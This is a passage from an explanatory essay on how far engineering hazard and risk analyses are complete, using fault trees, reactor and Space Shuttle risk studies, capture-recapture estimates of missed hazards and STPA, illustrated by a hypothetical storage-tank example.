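Vesely and colleagues say that the faults on a tree "are not exhaustive" and include only those the analyst considers most credible. Their remark about errors on the conservative side applies only to double counting in the sum, which caused an error of less than half a per cent for the tank. Other shortcuts lower the result. In large trees, for example, analysts generally calculate only the cut sets with one or two components, because longer ones look negligible if the faults are independent.

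The calculated figure can still be higher than the true one if the inputs are pessimistic. Suppose the engineers cautiously assume that each sensor reads low in 1 fill in 25. The tree then gives 16 in 10,000, which is above the true 11 even though the engineers never thought of the light liquid. But if the light liquid came once in 500 fills, the true figure would be 21 and the calculated one would be too low. The engineers chose 1 in 25 because of what they knew about sensors, so it would be luck if it also allowed enough for the liquid.

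Analysts can also leave out things that prevent harm. A driver who sees liquid running down the side of the tank might stop the pump after a few litres, so a fault tree that omits the driver would overstate the chance of a large spill. Analysts cannot assume that such overestimates balance the effect of missing causes.

### The argument over the Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry has argued about these problems since the 1970s, when the US government used fault trees to estimate the risk of reactor meltdowns. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project, describes it as a three-year, $3 million effort under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission. Some commission officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes. The 1975 final report gave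 very low accident probabilities, and its summary presented them more confidently than the limited data justified. Critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but not all of its execution. They wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing fault trees. They cared whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had omitted only small contributions. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk, a test the light liquid would easily meet.

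They also separated two ways in which the study might be incomplete. The team might have lacked the engineering insight to think of an important accident, or it might have thought of many unlikely accidents and stopped calculating too soon. Analysts can check for the second problem with a rough sum, but not the first, because they can't include accidents that nobody has thought of. For example, a thousand discarded accidents, each with a thousandth of the calculated risk, would together double it. The study team reported that its discarded accidents added little, and the group saw no reason to doubt this but did not verify it.

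The group could not agree on how much unidentified accidents might add to the risk. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new type of accident that would double the estimated risk, and several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed few if any warning signs of one. Some members concluded that unidentified accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor but not by ten. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about the combined probability of all the known and unknown accidents in such a complex system.

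Von Hippel's doubt seems reasonable because the operating record could show so little. Even 300 reactor-years without a meltdown would rule out, with 95% confidence, only meltdown rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. That limit is well above the study's estimate, so unlisted accidents could still be many times more likely than all the listed ones together.

The group also found pessimistic assumptions in the study. The analysts had often followed regulators' cautious conventions, and had not counted the benefit of operators improvising during an accident. The group could not tell whether these assumptions outweighed the omissions, so it could not say whether the overall figure was too high or too low. It was sure only that the study's margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. Lewis repeated in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the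 study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

The Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the American electricity companies, was more confident. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were most likely quite pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. That limit has to allow for unlisted accidents as well as errors in the listed ones, so it is also a claim about how complete the list is.

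### Completeness uncertainty

Engineers now call this kind of calculation probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values used in the model, such as whether a sensor reads low in 1 fill in 100 or 1 in 50. Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how a pump's seals behave after they lose cooling. Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to the risk that are missing from the model.

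Some of these omissions are deliberate. Analysts may leave out fires started by earthquakes because they expect them to add little, or the effects of ageing and poor management because there is no agreed way to model them. For known omissions, the guidance allows a bounding analysis, where analysts assume the worst credible outcome and show that its contribution would still be negligible. At the depot, the engineers might assume that every strong earthquake during a fill spills the tank. If such an earthquake occurs in one in a million fills, it raises the tree's probability of 1 in 10,000 by at most 1%, and they can safely leave earthquakes out.

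This conservatively covers a single omission, and it works only because somebody thought of earthquakes. Drouin and colleagues say that bounding analysis can't deal with unknown omissions, and leave those to other methods such as safety margins. When NRC staff review an application for completeness, they check its scope, its level of detail and the reasons for each exclusion. These checks are sensible, but an applicant can't give a reason for excluding something it never considered.

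### A branch for unknown causes

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose adding a branch labelled "unknown causes" to the tree, under an OR gate with the listed causes of an event. The branch has no basic events below it, so the analyst can't calculate its probability in the usual way. Instead, the analyst judges how often systems of this type fail for any reason, then works out how much of that the listed causes leave unexplained.

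Let P_T be the total probability of failure, P_K the part from known causes, as calculated from the tree, and P_U the part from unknown causes. If known and unknown causes are independent, the system avoids failure only when it escapes both, so

1 − P_T = (1 − P_K)(1 − P_U)

and therefore

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

Suppose the tree gives P_K = 0.1, while experience with similar systems suggests P_T = 0.3. Then P_U = 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. This is slightly more than the difference of 0.2 because known and unknown causes sometimes occur together. If P_K were higher than P_T, the formula would give a negative probability, a sign that the two estimates are inconsistent.

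Everett and Dezfuli call the ratio P_K / P_T the completeness factor. Here it is one third, so the analysis has identified a third of the risk. An ordinary fault tree effectively sets the factor to 1 and P_U to zero, which is equivalent to making the closed-world assumption.

Since nobody knows the factor exactly, they treat it as a range of values and use it to revise the estimate of P_T. If engineers expect P_T to be 0.3 and believe that their analyses usually find about 30% of the risk, they would expect the tree to give about 0.09. If it gives 0.2, either this analysis was unusually thorough or the system is worse than others of its type, and they should raise their estimate of P_T.

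At the depot, the method could have revealed that the fault tree was missing something. Suppose the company's other depots, with similar tanks and deliveries, have had 11 spills in 10,000 fills. With P_K at 1 in 10,000, P_U is about 10 in 10,000. The engineers still wouldn't know that the cause was a light liquid, but they would have good reason to investigate, because their tree explained only about a tenth of the spills.

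Where the branch goes on the tree matters. Suppose the engineers add it only under each sensor, and correctly estimate that unknown causes make each sensor read low in 1 fill in 1,000. Each sensor then reads low in about 1.1% of fills, and the AND gate multiplies the two figures to give 1.2 in 10,000, barely more than before. The calculation treats the unknown causes of the two low readings as separate, but the same liquid causes both. Everett and Dezfuli want a branch for unknown causes at every level of the tree, and for the tank the important one is directly under the top event.

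### Systems without a record

One objection is that P_T has to come from the record of similar systems, and a new kind of system has none. Everett and Dezfuli reply that most engineering builds on earlier designs, so people usually have a reasonable idea of how often a new design will fail. A new space launcher, for instance, is unlikely to be far more reliable than the best existing ones. They add that anyone with no belief about the total would have no grounds even to suspect unknown causes.

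The point about evolution is fair for launchers and storage tanks, but the further claim is too strong. An engineer can have good reason to suspect unknown causes, for example because earlier analyses of quite different machines turned out to be incomplete, and still not know whether those causes add 1% to the risk or multiply it by ten.

Everett and Dezfuli also consider a practical complaint, that the method requires too many estimates from the analyst. They answer that ordinary risk assessment avoids this work only by assuming that analysts know every cause, which is the most optimistic assumption possible. They argue that it would be better to start with a prior that expresses ignorance and update it with whatever evidence is available, including expert opinion and successful operation.

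This is more honest than assuming that P_U is zero, but a useful estimate for a rare and serious failure requires a great deal of evidence. A common way to express ignorance is to treat every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n fills without a spill, the expected probability of a spill on the next fill is then 1/(n + 2). The depot would need 998 safe fills to reach 1 in 1,000, and almost 10,000 to reach the figure calculated from the tree before the first delivery. A depot might accept a few spills while it collects that evidence, but the operator of a system whose first failure could kill many people has to decide without that evidence whether to run it.

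### NASA's margin for unknown risks

A simpler approach is to leave the tree unchanged and require its calculated probability to fall below the acceptable limit by some margin. Engineers on large projects routinely reserve money, time and weight for surprises, but they have seldom kept a similar reserve in calculated probabilities of disaster. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett propose that they should in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, which NASA funded. An independent panel that advises the agency on safety had asked in its 2014 report for "a healthy margin" between calculated risk and the acceptable limit.

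The method starts from a threshold, the highest total probability of loss that the agency will tolerate when a system first goes into operation. From this the engineers subtract a margin for risks that are unknown or that people have noticed but underrated. What remains is the requirement, the most that the known risks may add up to. If r is the expected ratio of the unknown and underrated risks to the known ones, then

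requirement = threshold / (1 + r).

Benjamin and colleagues suggest values of r that depend on the technology, the organisation and the pressure of time. They chose them mainly by looking back at launchers and the Space Shuttle. In outline, the guidelines are:

| r | Kind of system | Share of the threshold left for known risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | All |
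| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | Half |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and open management | A third |
| About 4 | As above, but with cost or schedule at least equal to safety and a hierarchical management | A fifth |
| Up to 9 | New technology, extreme time pressure and safety well behind cost or schedule | A tenth |

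Suppose the depot will tolerate 10 spills in 10,000 fills and chooses r = 4, so the known risks may add up to 2 in 10,000. The tree gives 1 in 10,000, so the tank passes, although its true figure of 11 in 10,000 is over the threshold. With r = 9, the known risks could add up to only 1 in 10,000, but the tank would still just pass, since the light liquid is ten times as likely to cause a spill as the listed faults. A margin helps only if it is at least as large as the omission, and the engineers must choose it without knowing what they left out.

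Multiplying by a ratio also assumes that unknown risks shrink when engineers reduce the known ones. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption for measures that protect against many hazards at once. For example, after foam broke from the Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and fatally damaged its wing, NASA began inspecting the Shuttles in orbit, which could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when a measure addresses only one known scenario. The depot's third pressure sensor is such a measure. It would cut the known risk to 0.01 in 10,000, and a margin with r = 9 would raise this only to 0.1, while the true figure would still be 10.

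## How many hazards do real analyses miss?

We invented the omission of the lighter liquid at the depot, so we know exactly what the engineers' list lacks. Nobody has a complete list of hazards for a real plant, so researchers who want to measure omissions need a substitute. Some have compared two teams' lists. Others have removed parts of a list to see whether people notice, or compared predictions with the accidents that followed.

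Few people have tried to measure how many hazards real analyses miss. In *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* (1988), the Finnish researcher Suokas pointed out that critics often called safety analyses incomplete without a sound basis, because the methods had received little scientific evaluation. Most existing studies cover one project, one plant or one experiment, and their results differ widely.

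### Two contractors with the same requirement

The UK Ministry of Defence sometimes pays two companies to develop competing designs before choosing between them. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the two hazard lists from one such competition, which was for an unnamed piece of equipment for a land vehicle. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. They spent almost the same time on the early safety work, 344 and 350 hours.

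An independent safety auditor compared the two hazard logs halfway through this phase of the project. A second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, compared them again at the end.

The auditors first had to decide which entries meant the same thing. They could match "Exposure to excessive noise" with "High audible noise level", although the second might also cover noise that reveals a unit's position to an enemy. One contractor listed stress, poor training and poor technical manuals separately, while the other listed only "Human error". Some entries had no counterpart. For example, only the first contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the second listed inadequate ventilation. Both are ordinary hazards, and experienced safety engineers led both teams.

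At the midpoint, the first contractor's log contained 45 hazards and the second's contained 33. The logs had 22 hazards in common, so together the contractors had found 56. The first log lacked 11 of these, and the second lacked 23. Some of these differences were legitimate because the designs differed, but the ministry still warned the eventual winner about several possible omissions.

### Estimating what both teams missed

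Analysts can also use two lists to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Caseley and colleagues borrowed the method, called capture-recapture, from biologists who count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, a biologist catches some, tags them and puts them back. If half the fish in a second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the pond.

For hazards, the first team's list takes the place of the tagged fish. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers that the two teams found, N₁₂ the number that both found, and N the unknown total. If the second team is no more likely to find a hazard that the first team found than any other hazard, then its share of the first team's list should be about the same as its share of all hazards:

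N₁₂ / N₁ = N₂ / N

and therefore

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂.

At the midpoint, this gives a total of 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards. The contractors had found 56 between them, so about 11 or 12 hazards were on neither list.

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on contractor 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on contractor 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 56 | 46 |
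| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number on neither list | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| Estimated share found by contractor 1 | 67% | 85% |
| Estimated share found by contractor 2 | 49% | 88% |

By the end, the estimated number of hazards that both contractors had missed was less than one. Caseley and colleagues found this very encouraging and suggested that a team that identifies about 85% of the hazards early in a project may be doing reasonably well.

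Some of the improvement may not be real. The estimated total fell by about 20 hazards, which better searching alone would not explain. The contractors may have merged some entries or changed their designs, or the second auditor may have matched entries more generously than the first. The result is sensitive to such judgements. If the second auditor had rejected five of the 35 matches, the estimated total would have been 40 × 41 / 30, or about 55, and the estimated number of hazards on neither list would have been almost four.

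### Hazards that are hard for everyone

A larger problem is that some hazards are much harder to find than others. Imagine a system with 100 hazards, half of them easy and half hard. Each of two teams finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 45 + 5 = 50 hazards. If the teams work independently, both find 81% of the easy hazards (0.9 × 0.9) but only 1% of the hard ones (0.1 × 0.1), or 41 in all. The estimated total is then

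50 × 50 / 41 = 61.

Between them the teams have found 59 hazards, so it looks as if they have missed two. They have actually missed 41.

The estimate is too low because the teams overlap mainly on the easy hazards, and a large overlap makes both look thorough. In the extreme case, a hazard that neither team could find adds nothing to N₁, N₂ or N₁₂, so the formula gives the same total however many such hazards exist. If two teams at the depot both believed that the sensors measured level directly, they would both miss the lighter liquid, and they might well agree about every other hazard.

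Caseley and colleagues give a similar warning. If one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 20 of the same 30, the estimated total is exactly 30. The first team may have found every hazard, or the second may have made a cursory search and found only the obvious ones.

The estimate can also be too high if each team is good at finding what the other tends to miss, because the overlap will then be small. That seems less likely for two contractors who follow the same standard and have similar methods and staff, so I would treat their 46.9 as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

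### HAZOP against other methods and real incidents

A second team using the same method will tend to miss the same hazards as the first, so it also helps to compare the method's findings with other sources. Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, did both for HAZOP and for a method of analysing work tasks. Different people independently analysed the same object, which showed how far the results depended on the analyst. Suokas then compared each method's findings with those of other methods and with accident reports.

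Caseley and colleagues quote the main results for HAZOP as 89% coverage and 71% validity. Coverage is the share of hazards found by any of the methods that HAZOP also found, counting only the types of hazard it is meant to look for. Validity is the share of the hazards in the accident reports that it found. Validity matters more to people who work at a plant, since an accident can come from a hazard outside the method's scope. Even 71% may overstate the share of all hazards that HAZOP finds, because some may not have caused an accident yet.

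Analysts agreed perfectly in only one of three HAZOP experiments, and agreement fell as low as 50% when Suokas included the events and standing conditions that lead to accidents. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed many omissions to the search process in both methods, which prompts people instead of working through every possibility as an algorithm would.

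Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, ran a larger test using 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. For each incident, they judged which of the contributing factors analysts would have identified by applying HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods to the whole plant. Overall, they judged that 55% of the factors would have been identified. The share was highest for physical factors (66%), lower for human factors (49%) and lowest for management and information factors (33%). Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were especially hard to identify.

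Nobody had applied the methods to these plants for the test, so the percentages depend on the evaluators' judgement. People who already know what went wrong may find it easy to believe that a team would have thought of it, which would make 55% too high. But incidents are a biased sample of hazards. A hazard that a plant's staff identify and deal with properly usually causes no incident and never enters the sample, so 55% could be too low as a measure of everything the methods find.

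### A distillation unit in Denmark

The most detailed of these studies, *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982), followed one small chemical plant from its first drawings to its first run. The plant boiled methanol off another chemical, one batch at a time. Methanol vapour is poisonous, but the greater danger was fire.

The team started with a HAZOP. It then did what it called an action error analysis, going through the operating instructions and asking what would happen if the operator did each step too early, too late, not at all or to the wrong piece of equipment. Next, it used a checklist based on about 2,000 accidents, and finally it inspected the plant.

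The HAZOP led to 12 changes in the design, and the action error analysis led to another 23. HAZOP is in principle a complete analysis of disturbances, so Taylor and colleagues asked why it had missed so much. One reason was that nobody had yet written the operating procedures when the HAZOP took place. Another was that a batch plant has no single normal state. A valve that should be open in one step may be dangerous if it stays open in the next, but a team that does not know the steps cannot recognize this as a deviation.

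By the authors' count, the HAZOP and the action error analysis together found 99% of the roughly 200 significant hazards that anyone could have identified from the drawings. Staff found about 20 more only when they prepared the finished plant for use, which lowered the share found by the two analyses to about 90%. One problem found at this stage involved drain taps on a steam jacket. The installers had fitted them neatly, but a jet of hot water from them would hit the covering of another pipe and splash the operator.

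Taylor and colleagues openly assume that they had by then found every hazard, and all these percentages depend on that assumption. Their study of completeness therefore relies on the closed-world assumption too. They wrote just after the plant started up and called their work a "Half Term Report" because only several years of operation could properly test the analysis.

They also distinguish completeness as the share of hazards an analysis finds from completeness as the share of the actual risk it covers. The two can differ greatly. The depot's fault tree contains nine combinations of faults and omits one cause, the lighter liquid, so it is 90% complete by count, but the liquid causes about nine in ten of the spills. The 90% for the Danish plant is also a count, so the missing tenth could have contained most of the risk or very little of it.

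The team had a rule that no single failure should release liquid from the plant. Shortly before the plant went into operation, they found that one fault in the electronic controller could open the valve at the bottom of the boiling vessel at any time, even when the vessel was full of boiling methanol. They had noticed the general problem much earlier and assigned somebody to solve it, but the written note was ambiguous and some partial improvements followed, so nobody solved it completely.

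Taylor (1981), in a companion report, *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argues that an analyst should at least know which types of hazard he has covered and which remain uninvestigated. This aim is more modest and more realistic than finding every hazard. It would have helped with the operating steps, which the team knew it had not yet examined, but not with the valve.

### Do people notice when something is missing?

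Several people usually read a hazard list before anyone relies on it, but they can still miss a large gap. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), a case study of hazard reviews in the oil and gas industry, says that a "check the box" mentality persists even though incidents keep revealing missed hazards. Readers can also overlook a gap when they are trying to do the job well.

The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported an experiment in 1978 that used a fault tree for a car that will not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes it. The researchers gave 93 students a tree with six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. The tree also had a seventh branch, "all other problems". The students had to imagine 100 trips delayed because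 a car would not start, and estimate how many each branch accounted for.

Another 29 students received a pruned tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. The experimenters warned them in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". If these students had allowed for the three missing branches, they would have assigned those failures to "all other problems". The experimenters later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

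| Share of starting failures | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and engine | 53.3% | 85.7% | 55.7% | 78.5% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | Not shown | 38.1% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | – | 46.8% | – | 44.1% |

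The share that the students assigned to "all other problems" should have risen sixfold, from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it less than doubled. They assigned most of the missing share to the branches still shown. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. A third group, whose tree instead lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, assigned 22.7% to "all other problems" when it should have assigned 61.1%.

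The mechanics transferred about two fifths of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with only about a sixth for the students. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as everyone else, which slightly understates how well they did. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, and the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of what was missing, in a subject they dealt with every day.

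A follow-up experiment gave the same result. More worryingly, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that the car would fail to start. So an omission can lower people's estimate of the total risk as well as distort how they divide it among causes. Analysts who add a branch for unknown causes to a fault tree and judge its size by intuition will therefore probably make it too small.

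The experiment's weakness is that it used other people's guesses, not garage records, as its standard of comparison. Seeing the full tree may have distorted those guesses. In a related test, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when the tree showed them as two branches instead of one. Students who saw the three extra branches may have given them too much weight, in which case 46.8% is too high a target. Even so, both groups were estimating the same thing, and their answers differed only because their trees showed different branches.

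There were also more innocent explanations. The categories may have been ambiguous, so that people who thought of a faulty starter filed it under "battery". Or people may have trusted the diagram, since a reader might reasonably assume that it included the main problems and left little for "all other problems". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both against a third explanation, availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when they come easily to mind.

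They gave participants cover stories that made the tree more or less credible. Separately, they observed how people thought of causes for a fault and sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem. Ambiguity made matters worse wherever the designers of a tree could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect, although people had clear ideas about what a credible tree should look like.

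It would therefore probably be better for reviewers to write down their own causes before they look at anyone else's, much as the two defence contractors did because they were competitors. Telling reviewers to be suspicious of the list might be enough if trust were the problem, but suspicion will not help them think of a cause the list omits.

### Reactors and rockets

A third way to look for omissions is to compare a predicted risk with what later happened. Benjamin and colleagues did this for several industries to choose the margins they proposed to NASA.

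The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt in about 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three accidents in which a core melted: Three Mile Island in the United States, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and Fukushima in Japan. That is one accident in about 5,000 years of operation, or four times the predicted rate. Two of the three happened in the first 4,000 years or so, a rate about ten times the prediction.

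Benjamin and colleagues argue that the excess came from causes the analysis left out. At Three Mile Island, the operators could not work out what was wrong from the control room's instruments, a possibility the study had not included in its calculation. The accident happened in 1979, about six months after the Lewis group reported that no important new type of accident had turned up. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk, which would leave one accident in about 15,000 years and make the prediction look quite good.

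Three accidents are a small sample. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, we would expect about 0.75 accidents in that time, with a 4% chance of three or more. The comparison also mixes reactor designs, since the study analysed American reactors and Chernobyl's was a very different Soviet design. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underrated risk too.

Rockets fail often enough to give better statistics. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 families of launchers that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had made at least five launches, and 21 of those families' first 75 launches (five each) failed, or 28%. Over all 3,665 launches of the 19 families, the failure rate was about 7%. New launchers were about four times as likely to fail as launchers in general. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to engineers finding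 and fixing faults that had been unknown or underestimated.

Most of these programmes never calculated a risk in advance, so the fourfold difference doesn't directly measure what hazard lists omit. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the known risk afterwards from the pattern of failures, and they note that other researchers have obtained very different early failure rates from the same data. Their results still vary in a plausible way. They put the initial risk at about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which were developed in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas.

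For another American rocket, Delta, they found almost no difference. Its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Delta's hazard list was better because Thor's failures had already revealed some of the hazards. For all these vehicles and the Space Shuttle, the risk of losing the vehicle halved after about 40 flights.

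### The Shuttle accidents and their known causes

The Space Shuttle is the best documented case. In 1982 a consulting firm used engineering judgement to estimate the chance of losing a crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later another firm, relying more on data, estimated about 1 in 35. NASA's first partial risk assessment, in 1995, gave 1 in 131. The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two crews died, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

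*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's final risk model, which included what engineers had learned in 30 years, to calculate the risk of losing a crew at earlier points in the programme. The risk was about 1 in 12 for the first flight and barely improved over the first 25, the last of which ended in the Challenger accident. It then fell in steps, mostly after accidents had forced NASA to make changes. But it rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank, because more debris then struck the Shuttle.

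To estimate how much a contemporary analysis would have missed, Benjamin and colleagues modified Hamlin's model. They replaced the probabilities of a booster failure and of damage from debris with the values they thought analysts would have used if neither of the two accidents had happened. The actual risk was about five times this version's estimate just before flight 25, and about three times its estimate before flight 87.

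Both sides of this comparison come from models. Nobody made a detailed risk assessment before flight 25, so Benjamin and colleagues had to reconstruct one, and one of the researchers chose the altered probabilities knowing the flight's outcome. The factor of five is therefore rough. The 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 was too low by a factor of less than three, while the 1982 estimate was wrong by a factor of at least 80.

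More importantly, Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the causes of the Challenger and Columbia accidents were known but underrated. Challenger broke up after hot gas leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its boosters, and foam from the fuel tank led to the loss of Columbia. Engineers knew before either accident that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues believe that testing and experience with earlier rockets had removed most of the unknown risks before the shuttle's first flight.

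The hazards that killed the two crews were already known, but people had misjudged them, so a longer list would not have saved either crew. The factor of five therefore does not measure how much was missing from NASA's list. Benjamin and colleagues blame confidence built up by earlier successes, and poor testing of the models used to judge the danger. For instance, the model for foam hitting the front edge of the wing had not been properly checked over the full range of flight conditions.

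NASA's 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger were weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if every flight carried a 1 in 12 chance of disaster, a run of 24 safe flights would happen about one time in eight. If the risk were 1 in 35, it would happen about half the time. NASA could not have distinguished between these two risks from its flight record, let alone shown that the risk was as low as 1 in 1,000.

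The two defence contractors also disagreed about hazards that were on both of their lists. They gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 shared hazards, and in two cases one contractor rated a hazard negligible while the other rated it catastrophic. Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one of the designs, but the auditors could look for explanations only because both contractors had written down an estimate for the same hazard.

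## How does STPA look for hazards that component lists do not contain?

The depot's tank can overflow even when every sensor and valve works, so engineers who begin with broken parts have little reason to look for that overflow. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with such cases in mind. Analysts begin with the hazards and a diagram of who or what controls the system. They then work out how that control could go wrong, and they consider individual parts only late in the analysis.

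### Losses as a control problem

STPA rests on an accident model, a general account of why losses happen. In the older model behind FMEA and fault trees, a loss comes at the end of a chain of failures. Engineers prevent it by making parts more reliable or by putting barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if parts behave in the system as they do when examined alone, and if they affect one another in direct, known ways. Those assumptions fit electromechanical machines better than systems full of software.

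Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. A loss happens when controls don't adequately enforce the limits on a system's behaviour, called safety constraints. These controls include interlocks, maintenance procedures, training and government regulation. A component failure, such as a stuck valve, can break a constraint, but it is only one kind of cause. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, instead of by the probability and severity of failures.

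The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how a spacecraft can be lost with every component working as specified. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

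In STAMP, the basic unit is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. It chooses those actions using its process model, which represents the state of the process. An operator's process model is a set of beliefs, while a simple machine's may be one number in memory. The lander's process model registered a landing that had not happened.

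People's process models can also be wrong. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, operators at Shell Moerdijk expected alarms and pressure swings during start-up and thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. Nothing in the control room showed them how fast the temperature was rising, and the designers had not set up the control system to stop a runaway reaction.

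### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The handbook by Leveson and Thomas divides STPA into four steps. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, and then on the hazards that could lead to them. For the depot, the losses might be injury to people and the escape of toxic liquid, and three of the hazards might be:

- H-1: The tank can receive liquid when it has no room for it.
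- H-2: Liquids that react with each other can mix in the tank.
- H-3: The pressure in the filling line is higher than the line can bear.

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the tank must not be able to receive liquid when it is full. Leveson and Thomas also suggest constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway, such as that somebody must detect the flow into a full tank and stop it before it causes a loss. They advise against naming a device at this stage, because engineers who have settled on one may overlook a better solution.

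In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their control actions, the feedback they receive and the processes they control. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The depot office is at the top because it decides which deliveries to accept. Below it are the driver, the level controller and the emergency trip, none of which commands the others. All three act on the process at the bottom, the filling of the tank.

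| Controller | Control actions | What it needs to know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot office | Accept or refuse a delivery | Which product is arriving | Delivery note |
| Driver | Start or stop the pump | Whether the tank has room | None from the tank |
| Level controller | Open or close the inlet valve | Whether the tank is nearly full | Level signal A |
| Trip | Close the second valve | Whether the tank is nearly full | Level signal B |

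The feedback column lists "level signal A" rather than "pressure sensor A" because the diagram shows functions, and Leveson and Thomas usually leave sensors out until the last step. An arrow on the diagram does not imply that a command will be obeyed or that feedback will be accurate.

Just drawing the diagram can reveal a flaw. The driver controls the pump but cannot see the level, so an engineer might add a display at the loading bay. But if the display repeated signal A, it would show 80% when the tank was full of the lighter liquid.

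### Four types of unsafe control action

The third step is to go through the control actions and find the situations in which each would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types:

1. Not providing the control action leads to a hazard.
2. Providing it leads to a hazard.
3. The controller provides a potentially safe control action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The control action stops too soon or lasts too long. This applies only to actions that have a duration.

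A full statement of an unsafe control action names the controller, the type, the control action, the context that makes it unsafe and the hazard it can lead to. For the command to close the inlet valve, the analysts might write:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not close the inlet when the tank is nearly full | H-1 |
| Provided | The controller closes the inlet abruptly while the lorry's pump is running | H-3 |
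| Wrong time or order | The controller closes the inlet too late, after the tank has run out of room | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The controller stops closing the inlet before the valve has fully shut, when the tank is nearly full | H-1 |

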